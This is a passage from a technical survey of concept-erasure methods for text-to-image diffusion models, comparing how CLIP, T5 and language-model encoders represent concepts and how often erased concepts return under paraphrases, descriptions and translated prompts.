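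Because tracing no longer gave a clear target, they developed LocoGen, which searches the U-Net instead. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the vectors of a different prompt, such as "a painting", while the other layers still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighbouring layers were enough to control each attribute. LocoGen also found controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but their position depended on the prompt, with Van Gogh's style controlled at layer 12 and Monet's at layer 16.

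Five people rated the change in 132 pairs of images on a scale of 1 to 5, and 92.6% of their ratings were above 1, meaning they saw at least some change. That is a lenient threshold, and only 37.5% of the ratings for style were 4 or higher. The check covered four generators with CLIP encoders but not DeepFloyd.

The companion method, LocoEdit, then makes a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices of the controlling layers. It maps the vector of the subject's last token to that of a replacement. The edit worked on the CLIP-based generators, but on DeepFloyd it produced images with no recognisable meaning. The failed edits were in the U-Net's cross-attention, so they don't directly show whether an edit inside T5 would work.

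Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute the editing failure to T5's bidirectional attention. In CLIP, the last subject token summarizes the name, but in T5 an earlier word such as "house" may also carry information about "Van Gogh". They argue that editing only the last token therefore misses part of the concept, while editing every token would destroy too much other information. Their evidence is an attention map from T5's last layer, in which words attend heavily to later words. The map shows that information can flow from later words to earlier ones, but not that this caused the failure. A direct test would edit different sets of tokens, or compare two encoders on the same backbone.

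The hypothesis also fits the symptom poorly. If other tokens still carried the style, the edited model should have gone on painting like Van Gogh. Meaningless images suggest that the edit also changed how the backbone reads ordinary words. Like UCE, the edit also moves vectors that resemble the edited one. If it maps a single vector $c$ to a target $v^*$, the output for another vector $x$ changes by

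$$(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,\frac{c^Tx}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is small and $x$ is as long as $c$, a word whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the subject's receives about 60% of the change. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for every generator, although encoders differ in the length and similarity of their vectors. Bidirectional attention could still be the cause in a different way, by making the vectors of all the words in a prompt resemble one another.

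Two other results suggest that T5 doesn't spread concepts very far. Spingarn and colleagues removed the context from T5's vectors and still got good images of what the prompts named. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an erasure method for transformer-based generators. It reports that in FLUX, blocking all attention to the tokens of a concept's name can remove the concept from images made with simple prompts. If T5 had copied much of the concept into the other words, the images should still have shown it. The technique is fragile when the wording changes, and neither experiment used DeepFloyd.

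### T5's nearest words and the size of its output

Fan and colleagues give two further reasons why erasure methods built for CLIP transfer badly to T5. The first is their conclusion that T5 is made for whole sentences and that its vectors for single words are unreliable. They compared T5's vector for "nude" with the vectors of more than 30,000 entries in its vocabulary, using cosine similarity, and the three nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". When they asked three chat models for synonyms, the models gave words such as "naked" and "unclothed".

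The test covers one word, and Fan and colleagues give no result for CLIP, so it can't show that T5 is worse than CLIP. The comparison with chat models is also uneven, because they answered a question about synonyms while T5 supplied only a vector. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists largely of word fragments, and T5 learned to encode text in context, so a lone word is an unusual input. Cosine similarity also gives every direction in the vector equal weight, whereas a backbone learns which directions matter for drawing, so two words can be far apart by this measure and still lead to the same picture.

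Image generation is a better test of whether T5 represents meaning. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained the same U-Net from scratch with different text encoders. The U-Net scored 0.741 on following complex prompts with T5-XXL and 0.622 with a CLIP model, so T5 evidently carries a good deal of usable meaning.

The "nude" test supports the narrower conclusion that cosine similarity between single T5 vectors is a poor way to find related words. Some erasure methods use this similarity to choose which concepts to protect. If "deer" scores as close to the erased word, such a method will protect "deer" and may leave out concepts that the erasure could damage. Fan and colleagues therefore use a language model to choose the concepts.

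Their second reason is the size of T5's output. T5 gives FLUX up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 1,048,576 numbers per prompt. The CLIP encoder of early Stable Diffusion gives 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136. T5's maximum sequence is about 3.3 times longer and its vectors are 5.3 times longer, which makes its output 17.7 times larger. Fan and colleagues round this to 18.

The size of the encoder's output matters for methods that search through many candidate prompts during training, such as EAP, which protects unrelated concepts by repeatedly selecting new prompts to train against. Storing the full output for 30,000 candidates at two bytes per number would take about 63 gigabytes with T5 and 3.5 with CLIP, and each comparison between candidates takes 18 times as much arithmetic with T5. Fan and colleagues call the search computationally prohibitive on T5. The factor of 18 is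 an upper figure because most of T5's 256 positions are empty for a short prompt. A search limited to the ten or so tokens of a phrase would take only about 5.3 times as much arithmetic as with CLIP. Running the larger backbone on each candidate adds computation that doesn't depend on the encoder.

### How meaning builds up across layers

Causal tracing finds sites where a repair is sufficient, but it doesn't show how the representation develops after them. To show this, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, generated images from the encoder's intermediate layers. They took the vectors of all tokens after a given layer, passed them through the encoder's final normalisation step, and gave them to the unchanged backbone to generate an image. They did this at every fourth layer, with four random seeds per prompt, for DeepFloyd's T5 (25 layers) and the CLIP encoder of Stable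 Diffusion 2.1 (24 layers). Human annotators and GPT-4V, a vision-language model, then answered about 66,000 questions about the images.

In T5, a single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Earlier layers often represented the prompt as a bag of concepts, with the right things but not the relations between them. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer gave a cake resting on a cloud.

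Common animals also appeared in earlier layers than uncommon ones. The kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate pictures of the dik-dik, a small antelope, came mostly from the top layers. For uncommon animals, pictures from successive T5 layers showed first some animal, then one of the right broad kind, and finally the species. In CLIP, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it. For 30 celebrities, a general human form appeared first, and faces became recognisable only in the last layers.

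The encoders also differed on sentences with two nouns. In T5, the noun that the other depends on grammatically tended to emerge first, regardless of its position in the sentence. It did so in 50.8% of cases when it was the first noun and in 51.6% when it was the second. In CLIP, the first noun in the sentence tended to emerge first, regardless of its grammatical role.

These results suggest that a concept may not sit in one place. An edit in T5's early layers seems to act before the model has formed a representation of the rare character or little-known landmark that the prompt names. Such an edit could still block the name, because its tokens are already present. A description is harder to block because its meaning depends on relations that tend to form in later layers. If T5 ever represents a name and its description similarly, it probably does so in the upper layers. This is an inference,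 since Toker and colleagues studied named animals, people and objects, not descriptions of them.

The backbone was trained only on the final layer's vectors, so if an early layer gives no dik-dik, the animal may be missing from the vectors or present in a form that the backbone can't use. Toker and colleagues based their main results on prompts for which the final image was correct. Among prompts that failed, about 80% of those for simple relations and single coloured objects had a correct image at an earlier layer. This was uncommon for rare animals and famous people, which suggests that the encoder had never retrieved the information.

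### What padding tokens carry

Generators usually extend a short prompt to a fixed length with padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. An erasure method that edits only the concept's tokens would miss anything the encoder had copied into the padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests for such copies by encoding the full padded prompt and, separately, a prompt made only of padding. It then replaces the vectors for either the prompt's tokens or its padding with vectors from the padding-only prompt, and examines the images the backbone generates. The researchers used 500 prompts, each with ten random seeds, on six generators.

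The outcome depended on whether the developers had trained the encoder for image generation. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which kept their encoders frozen, the prompt's own tokens reproduced the normal images almost exactly, and the padding alone gave images nearly unrelated to the prompt. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 both use T5, so this is further evidence that T5 doesn't spread a concept over every position.

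The result reversed in a generator that pairs a U-Net with the decoder model LLaMA, adapted by training on images. The researchers measured the difference from the normal images with KID, a metric related to FID for which lower is better. The padding alone scored 0.48 and the prompt's tokens alone scored 7.37, so the padding alone reproduced the normal images more closely. Most of the information was in the padding closest to the prompt. When the researchers weakened the adaptation, fewer padding tokens carried information, which suggests that the training had caused the model to put information in the padding.

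Erasure methods that retrain the encoder, such as TEA, might move information about a concept into padding that was previously empty. Checking only the concept's own tokens would then suggest that the concept was gone. *Padding Tone* doesn't test erasure, and its adapted model was trained with a different objective, so this is only a possibility.

Joint attention gives padding another way to acquire meaning. In FLUX, the padding starts out uninformative, but the backbone writes to it while the image forms. Experiments that replaced tokens before every attention block at every denoising step showed this. Images made from the padding alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the normal images, against 0.46 for images made from neutral padding and 0.91 for images made from the prompt's tokens alone. For a prompt about a cosy living room with a raccoon asleep on the couch, the padding alone gave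 a cosy-looking image that matched the prompt poorly. The padding seemed to carry visual character more than subject matter. This could matter for style erasure, because the padding might hold information about a painter's style. Qwen-Image's template tokens play a similar role, so in FLUX too, blocking attention to the tokens of the painter's name in late blocks may come too late, whereas an encoder edit acts before the backbone has written anything to the padding.

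### Which layers of a language model supply the conditioning

With a decoder language model, users must choose which layer to read from, a choice that CLIP and T5 users rarely face. *Qwen-Image* uses the last layer. *Semantic Routing* (2026) says the usual practice is to take a single layer, most often the second-to-last. *Exploring the Deep Fusion of Large Language Models and Diffusion Transformers* (2025) explains that the last layer is a questionable choice because it serves to predict the next token. At "Eiffel", for example, it may hold more about the likelihood of "Tower" than about the meaning of "Eiffel".

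Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by training 27 models that differed only on the text side. The models used 12 encoders, the U-Net design of Stable Diffusion 2 and 46 million captioned images. GPT-4o scored how well the images matched 1,600 complex prompts, with higher scores for better matches. Random variation in the score was at most 0.003.

| Encoder | Hidden states used | Score |
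|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Last layer | 0.622 |
| T5-XXL | Last layer | 0.741 |
| T5-XXL | Normalised average of all layers | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 0 (first) | 0.375 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 32 | 0.710 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 33 (last) | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain average of all layers | 0.731 |
| Mistral-7B | Normalised average of all layers | 0.769 |

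Mistral's middle layer beat its last one, and no single layer that they tried matched T5. Only the normalised average did better than T5. *GRAN-TED* (2025) gives the formula, in which $h_i$ are the hidden states of layer $i$ and $N$ is the number of layers:

$$c_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{LayerNorm}(h_i)$$

The normalisation puts every layer on the same scale, so layers with large values don't dominate the average. T5 gained only 0.006 from the same treatment, which suggests that its last layer already contains most of what the backbone can use.

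The pattern was less clear in *DiT-Air* (2025), which compared layers of a 56-layer language model and preferred layers 28 and 42 for their balance of word-level detail and overall meaning. The final layer still did well on GenEval, so the best layer depends partly on the test.

How much an encoder edit can remove depends on which layers it changes and which layers the generator reads. Changing the weights of one layer affects only that layer and later ones. If the generator reads a normalised average of the layers, an edit halfway up the model leaves about half of the terms untouched, including the early states that identify the words of the name. Editing the first layers would affect nearly every term, but if decoder models resemble T5, the edit would act before the model has combined the words of a description. A method that aims to catch both the name and its descriptions may therefore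 need to edit several depths at once. A generator that reads a single late layer is simpler to edit, because a change anywhere below that layer can affect everything the backbone receives.

All of these comparisons measure how well images follow prompts, and none traces a particular concept through a language model. Decoder models use causal attention, as CLIP does, so if Basu, Rezaei and colleagues are right about T5, an edit to the last subject token should work better with Mistral than with T5. The models that Wang, Ge and colleagues trained would suit this test well because they share a U-Net design, training data and cross-attention, and differ only in the text vectors.

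## Tests of erased models with paraphrases, descriptions and other languages

A simpler test than tracing a concept inside the encoder treats the whole generator as a black box. Researchers erase a concept under one wording, prompt for it under another, and measure how often it appears in the images. This test works on any architecture, but its results apply only to the generator tested. The four studies below all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose U-Net receives the output of a single CLIP encoder through cross-attention.

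### Erasing a paraphrase and asking by name

In an appendix to the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased the Eiffel Tower without using its name. They applied ESD-x, the variant that trains only the cross-attention weights, to five phrases: "Parisian Iron Lady", "Famous Tower in Paris", "A famous landmark of Paris", "Paris's Iconic Monument" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". They generated 100 images from prompts that named the tower, such as one about a musician playing in front of it. The unedited model drew the tower in 79 of them, and after erasure the average was 38.

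Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and does not overfit to its words. The result partly supports this, since none of the five phrases contains "Eiffel" and only one contains "tower", yet erasing them removed about half of the Eiffel Tower's appearances. The paper gives only the average, so one phrase may have worked well and another hardly at all. It doesn't name a detector or report whether other Paris landmarks also disappeared, which would be a likely side effect of erasing "a famous landmark of Paris".

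The test can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the effect. CLIP may give the phrases and the name partly similar vectors, so that changing the weights for one also affects the other. Alternatively, the effect may come from the images ESD trains on, which are partly denoised images that the model generates for the phrase. If those images already show the tower, training changes how the backbone treats tower-like images in general.

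Someone who wants to remove a landmark would normally erase its name and worry that paraphrases could still produce it. Gandikota and colleagues also tested this case, but they report only that the results were similar. If that means another drop of about half, paraphrases would still be roughly half as effective as before after an edit aimed at "Eiffel Tower".

### Keeping the name and changing the scene

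Even when the prompt contains the concept's name, the words around it matter. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) erased five objects at once: cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. They then generated images from 2,500 prompts. The simplest asked for "an image of" the object, and the others placed it in a scene or specified a close, middle or distant view. They counted an erasure as successful if the object was missing from a ResNet-50 classifier's five best guesses.

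ESD succeeded on 93.4% of the simplest prompts but only 64.4% of those that added a scene. EAP's success rate fell from 96.6% to 76.2%, and that of AGE, another method that trains the model's weights, fell from 81.4% to 57.2%. UCE's rate hardly changed, going from 86.4% to 86.0%.

CLIP's causal attention may explain this. In a prompt such as "a cassette player on the stage floor", the name influences the vectors of "stage" and "floor", which are not part of the training of a method that uses only the bare name. Those vectors may contain enough information about the object for the model to generate it again. Pham and colleagues didn't test this. Their more general explanation is that a concept covers a wide area around the one point its name picks out.

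They support that account with a small experiment on the unedited model. They added random noise to the text vectors of "a photo of church" and checked whether "church" was still among the classifier's five best guesses. It was for 91% of images at a noise ratio of 0.3, 54% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.8. A broad region of text vectors therefore produces a church, at least in the directions that random noise covers.

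#### Training on varied contexts

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Diversified Unlearning, replaces the single name with about 20 prompts. A language model writes them, and the researchers keep only those for which the unedited model reliably draws the concept. For a method that trains on the model's predictions, each prompt joins a context $c$ to the erased concept $c_e$, and its target joins the same context to an anchor $c_a$:

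$$\big\lVert \epsilon(\tau(c+c_e))-\epsilon^*(\tau(c+c_a))\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is the model in training and $\epsilon^*$ is the frozen original. To erase an actor, for example, the model learns to treat a photo of him waving as a photo of a man waving. Both descriptions include waving, so training doesn't push the model to remove it.

On prompts with a scene, training on varied prompts raised ESD's success rate from 64.4% to 86.4% and EAP's from 76.2% to 89.2%. But on the bare name, ESD fell from 93.4% to 69.2% and EAP from 96.6% to 69.6%. Each model did best on prompts like those in its training. Adding the bare name to the varied prompts might make a model do well on both kinds, but the comparison doesn't include that version. AGE improved on both kinds of prompt but did more damage to other objects.

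When Pham and colleagues erased one actor with ESD, prompts in which he interacted with two other things gave the best balance between erasing him and keeping others. Long, busy scenes erased him less well, probably because the scene dominates the picture and his name influences it less. The number of prompts mattered little. The resemblance score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.20 to 0.35 with five prompts and to 0.05 with fifty.

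UCE needs a different version of the method, because solving for new weights on whole prompts would also erase words such as "waving". Pham and colleagues instead mix 0.1% of some related vectors with 99.9% of the name's vectors, and add the related vectors to the list of things to preserve. In a test on ten celebrities, this lowered the resemblance score from 4.48 to 2.83. Mixing in random noise instead gave 2.85 and preserved other celebrities better, so the improvement for UCE probably doesn't come from a fuller description of the concept.

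### Descriptions that leave out the name

To test prompts that don't name the erased concept, Pham and colleagues erased the video-game character Mario and generated 1,000 images at five levels of wording. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compared each image with a reference picture and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to a 100-point scale. The table gives the scores for three of the levels, and lower scores mean better erasure.

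| Method | Name alone | Name with a second character | No name | No name, after training on varied contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.63 | 17.25 | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| ESD | 9.75 | 17.88 | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| EAP | 6.13 | 15.13 | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 7.38 | 11.88 | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 5.25 |

The description of Mario's clothes and surroundings brought him back most strongly after UCE. This fits the algebra of UCE, which leaves a description unchanged if its vector is unlike the name's. Naming a companion such as Princess Peach also raised the score. With ESD, a prompt that showed Mario fighting scored 0.75, while prompts that paired him with another character scored 17.88. The companion may pull the picture back towards the game in which both appear.

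Training on varied contexts lowered the score for the description that doesn't name Mario with EAP and AGE but raised it with UCE, ESD and ACE. The extra prompts put the word "Mario" in different contexts but include no description that could replace it, so there was little reason to expect a consistent improvement. The paper's main text reports this comparison only for EAP, one of the two methods that improved.

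The scores in the nameless column come from one description and 200 random seeds. The paper gives no score for the unedited model, so UCE's 77 may be close to the score before any erasure. The ranking of methods is also specific to Mario. ACE was nearly perfect for Mario, but when the researchers erased ten celebrities at once, it had the worst score of the five methods, 29.45, compared with 4.48 for UCE.

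### Paintings, landmarks and other associations

A prompt can also evoke a concept by mentioning something that usually accompanies it. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested a model from which the SPM method had removed Van Gogh's style. When they asked it for a painting of a starry night, the result was still in his style. *The Starry Night* is one of his best-known works, and captions in the training data presumably link the word "night" to him.

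In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues tested the opposite direction by erasing *The Starry Night* itself, training on the picture instead of a phrase. They found little effect on Van Gogh's style or on other famous works. The painting's title and the painter's name therefore seem to produce similar pictures independently, so blocking one leaves the other largely effective.

Fuchi and Takagi give a second example, a prompt for a musician playing the guitar in front of "a landmark of Paris". The unedited model drew the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe, although the prompt named neither. When a prompt leaves the choice of landmark open, the model draws the most typical ones. Because nothing had been erased from this model, the example doesn't show that an erased tower returns.

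#### EraseEval

To measure whether erased concepts return, Fuchi and Takagi built a test called EraseEval and applied it to 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts (six objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and four public figures). For most concepts, GPT-4o wrote prompts that did not name the concept, and the researchers kept those for which the unedited model drew it. They generated five images per prompt. An image scored zero if both a captioning model and a separate vision model detected the concept. Otherwise, its score was its similarity to the unedited model's image for the same prompt, so higher is better.

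UCE and LocoEdit solve for new weights, while ESD, AC, SDD, SalUn and EAP train existing ones. SPM, MACE and Receler add small modules to the U-Net, and FMN weakens the image's attention to the concept. The first column below gives a related score, based on the similarity of image captions, for prompts that do name the style.

| Method | Four styles, named | Four styles, not named | Van Gogh, not named | Pikachu, not named |
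|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.008 | 0.611 |
| FMN | 0.974 | 0.190 | 0.000 | 0.664 |
| LocoEdit | 0.952 | 0.207 | 0.000 | 0.709 |
| ESD | 0.953 | 0.178 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| AC | 0.928 | 0.215 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SDD | 0.941 | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| SalUn | 0.977 | 0.231 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| EAP | 0.966 | 0.312 | 0.016 | 0.627 |
| SPM | 0.968 | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.446 |
| MACE | 0.949 | 0.294 | 0.000 | 0.624 |
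| Receler | 0.964 | 0.415 | 0.226 | 0.602 |

Every method handled named styles well. Without the artist's name, seven of the 11 scored zero for Van Gogh, meaning both checks found his style in every image. The averages over four styles overstate how well some methods work. ESD, AC, SalUn and SPM scored zero for Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai, so their averages come entirely from the contemporary illustrator Greg Rutkowski, for whom they scored between 0.71 and 0.92.

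Rutkowski's style may be harder to produce without using his name, since the public knows it less well than Van Gogh's. The checking models may also fail to recognise the style and so count images that still have it as clean. The researchers also wrote the prompts for Rutkowski by hand. The results don't show which explanation is right.

Only the scores of zero have a clear meaning. Scores between zero and one combine the share of clean images with their similarity to the original, so a score of 0.6 can mean that every image was clean and moderately similar, or that three quarters were clean and those were more similar. This can be misleading. SDD has the best score for unnamed styles, but on ordinary captions the agreement between its images and the text fell to about a third of the original model's. Its images seem to contain little of anything, including Van Gogh's style.

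A leak has nothing to do with wording if erasure also fails on prompts that name the concept. Fuchi and Takagi's version of ESD failed this way for cats, dogs and frogs, scoring zero even when the prompt named the animal. The effect of wording is clearer for styles, because the same edits worked when the prompt named the style and failed when it didn't.

In EraseEval, UCE resisted descriptions of Pikachu much better than ESD did (0.611 against 0.083), but in the Mario test ESD did better. Both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the encoder can't explain the difference. The tests used different characters, descriptions, settings and scores, any of which might explain it. A single prompt that describes one character without naming it is therefore weak evidence that one erasure method is safer than another.

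### Synonyms, subtypes and roles

*CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) collected alternative expressions on a larger scale. Its dataset, CorefConcept, covers 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. For each concept, a language model wrote 15 expressions for the same thing, called coreferences, and 15 related concepts that erasure should leave intact. Ten of the coreferences were used for training and five were held out for testing.

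The expressions vary widely. For Mickey Mouse, Xue and colleagues give the example "The first mouse character by Walt Disney", which identifies him by a fact. For a horse, the list includes subtypes such as "Arabian horse" and "mare". For Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, it includes "symbol of defiance", which could apply to many people. The language model also rated how certain the link was between each expression and its concept.

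Another model, Qwen2-VL, answered yes or no to whether each image showed the same concept. The table gives the percentage of yes answers. "Other words" means the five expressions absent from training.

| Method | Objects, named | Objects, other words | Characters, named | Characters, other words | Celebrities, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33 | 91.60 | 88.33 | 30.13 | 17.94 |
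| ESD-x | 3.33 | 39.92 | 3.33 | 7.73 | 10.76 |
| FMN | 4.00 | 50.45 | 4.93 | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| UCE | 1.27 | 8.40 | 1.17 | 6.57 | 3.03 |
| SPM | 36.00 | 33.29 | 16.86 | 10.13 | 19.41 |
| Receler | 2.40 | 7.09 | 0.27 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| MACE | 2.10 | 9.05 | 1.33 | 3.73 | 2.40 |
| RealEra | 48.88 | 72.60 | 3.33 | 14.66 | 11.53 |
| CRCE | 1.25 | 26.31 | 0.00 | 7.46 | 1.29 |

Without erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right object for 91.6% of the alternative expressions, but the right character for only 30.1% and the right celebrity for only 17.9%. After erasure, a low figure for characters or celebrities may therefore reflect how rarely the expressions worked even before erasure.

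After ESD-x, 44% of the unedited model's figure survived for objects, 26% for characters and 60% for celebrities. The share for objects is close to the 48% that survived in the Eiffel Tower test, although there the researchers erased the paraphrase and prompted with the name. Two small tests don't establish a rule, but both suggest that erasing one wording with ESD-x on a CLIP model removes only about half of what other wordings produce.

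UCE and Receler look far better on objects, with 8.40% and 7.09%. Much of this comes from general damage to the models, which after the same edits drew only 14.6% and 8.7% of the related objects they were meant to keep, compared with 80.6% before. But in the Mario test, UCE left other characters almost unchanged. Xue and colleagues ran UCE with its default settings, which may have protected too little.

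Xue and colleagues' method, CRCE, adds the alternative expressions to ESD's training. At each step, it draws five of them at random and trains the model to steer away from the concept for those expressions too. It also draws three related things and keeps the model's predictions for them at their original values. Expressions with a more certain link to the concept get more weight.

For objects, CRCE cut the success rate to 12.8% for expressions used in training and to 26.3% for new ones, compared with 39.9% for new ones with ESD-x. The paper's discussion quotes the 12.8% figure, which does not cover new expressions. For celebrities, the rate on new expressions was 1.3% with CRCE and 10.8% with ESD-x. For characters, it was 7.5% with CRCE and 7.7% with ESD-x, so training on ten extra expressions brought no visible benefit on five others.

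#### Why CLIP's own distances don't find the synonyms

RealEra is meant to erase related wordings without a list of them. It picks random points near the concept's vector and erases those as well. In the table, 72.6% of the alternative expressions for objects still worked after RealEra was applied, although Xue and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description because its code wasn't available.

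They attribute the result to CLIP's geometry. In CLIP's space, "dog" is a distance of 0.419 from "cat" but 0.539 from "guide dog" and 0.570 from "hound". A sphere around "dog" large enough to include "hound" therefore also includes "cat". A closed-form edit such as UCE has the same difficulty.

These distances are a CLIP counterpart to Fan and colleagues' nearest-word test of T5. They suggest that vector similarity doesn't reliably reflect meaning in CLIP either, though one word isn't enough to tell which encoder is worse.

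Erasing expressions associated with a concept can also damage other concepts. When CRCE erased the Joker, the list of expressions included "Gotham City antagonist", and afterwards the model could no longer draw Batman properly. The phrase describes the Joker correctly, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 strongly associates "Gotham City" with Batman.

### Translated prompts

Translating a prompt changes its words but keeps its meaning, so in principle it is a clean test of whether an edit removed the concept or only its English name. For each concept, the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, translates 1,000 prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

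How much translation changes a prompt depends on the concept. "Van Gogh" is spelled the same in all five languages, so a translated request for his style still contains the words that the edit targeted. The Eiffel Tower becomes "tour Eiffel" in French and "Eiffelturm" in German, which both keep "Eiffel". A church becomes "Kirche" in German and "chiesa" in Italian, which have no word in common with the English. Mickey Mouse is "Topolino" in Italian. An average over all concepts would combine prompts that barely differ from the English with others that act almost as synonyms.

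Interpreting the result also requires a baseline in each language. Suppose the unedited model draws a church for 90% of English prompts and 30% of German ones, and after the edit the figures are 9% and 15%. The leaks look similar, but the edited model still draws a church at a tenth of the original rate in English and half the original rate in German. If the encoder hardly understood German, the leak would be small regardless of the edit. Translation can therefore reveal leaks only to the extent that the encoder understands the language. All five languages in the benchmark use the Latin alphabet, so it doesn't show what happens with Chinese or Arabic prompts.

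### What results on a CLIP model imply for T5

Backbone edits can block a concept's name without blocking the concept itself. This happens because of how the edits work and doesn't depend on CLIP, so it can also happen with T5 or a decoder-LLM encoder. The CLIP results apply more directly to Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 than to generators without CLIP, because both use two CLIP encoders alongside T5.

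The size of the gap doesn't carry over to other generators. The leak rate for a description is how often the unedited generator draws the concept from it, multiplied by the share of those successes that survives the edit. In CorefConcept, these were 30.1% and 26% for characters under ESD-x, which gives the 7.7% in the table.

A generator with T5 might draw the right character from 80% of the same descriptions. If the share surviving the edit stayed at 26%, the leak would be about 21%. If T5 placed descriptions closer to names, so that the edit blocked more of them and the surviving share halved, the leak would be about 10%. If T5 placed them further from names and the share doubled, the leak would be about 41%. The 80% is an assumption, but the example shows that the leak can't be predicted even roughly from CLIP results, because the share drawn correctly before the edit and the share that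 survives it both depend on the encoder.

The result for names in new scenes could change too, because T5 can also put information about a name into the embeddings of the words before it. However, experiments by Spingarn and colleagues suggest that this information has little effect on the backbone.

None of the four studies compares encoders, because each used only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Running the same prompts on FLUX would not isolate the encoder's effect, since FLUX differs in many other ways. A researcher could make a like-for-like comparison by applying the same edit to two of the U-Nets that Wang, Ge and colleagues trained, running the same prompts on both, and reporting the rate before and after the edit.

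EraseEval keeps only descriptions that succeed on the unedited model. If a researcher running such a test selected prompts this way on a CLIP model and reused them with T5, the set would leave out every description that T5 understands but CLIP doesn't. A stronger encoder could leak more through those descriptions, so the researcher would have to choose the full list in advance and run all of it on both generators.

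## What generators with language-model encoders can infer from a prompt

An indirect prompt can produce an erased concept only if it could produce that concept before the edit. Tests of unedited generators therefore show which indirect prompts might still work after the edit.

The prompt "the tower on the Champ de Mars" describes the Eiffel Tower, which stands in that Paris park. A chat model would probably name the tower if asked, but an image generator normally runs the encoder once over the prompt and passes the hidden states of the prompt's tokens to the backbone. These states may contain a trace of "Eiffel", because language models are trained to form states that help predict what comes next. However, the backbone learned to interpret the encoder's output by training on captions. If captions of the tower nearly always named it, the backbone had little training in recognising that trace.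 More generally, *GRAN-TED* notes that it is difficult to ensure that a diffusion model can fully interpret the meaning in a language model's hidden states.

The prompt could also produce the Eiffel Tower with an encoder that has no information about Paris. Photographs taken in the park often show the tower, so the backbone may have linked the words "Champ de Mars" to it during training. Removing the tower's location from the encoder would then not affect the result.

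*Think-Then-Generate* (Kou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current generators only map text to pixels, even those with a language model as encoder. In the paper's example, Qwen-Image is asked for the holiday that celebrates the birth of Jesus Christ. It tends to draw Jesus, whom the prompt names, instead of a Christmas celebration, which has to be inferred.

### The WISE benchmark

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025) built *WISE*, a test of 1,000 prompts that avoid naming their target where possible. The prompts cover culture, including landmarks, celebrities, art and festivals (400 prompts), time and space (300), and biology, physics and chemistry (300). Generators must depict, for example, Einstein's favourite musical instrument or the sail-like building on Sydney's harbour. Human annotators edited the prompts and removed those with several equally plausible answers.

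GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$). The overall score, WiScore, runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{WiScore}=\frac{0.7\,C+0.2\,R+0.1\,A}{2}$$

A beautiful, realistic picture of the wrong thing can score 0.30, so the score is not a success rate. The table gives scores for generators whose encoders are known. For the "rewritten" columns, GPT-4o replaced each prompt with a direct one, such as "Carnation" for the plant that people often give on Mother's Day.

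| Generator | Text encoder | All prompts | All, rewritten | Culture | Culture, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| SDXL | Two CLIP models | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Two CLIP models and T5 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP models and T5 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
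| FLUX.1-schnell | T5, with pooled CLIP | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5, with pooled CLIP | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

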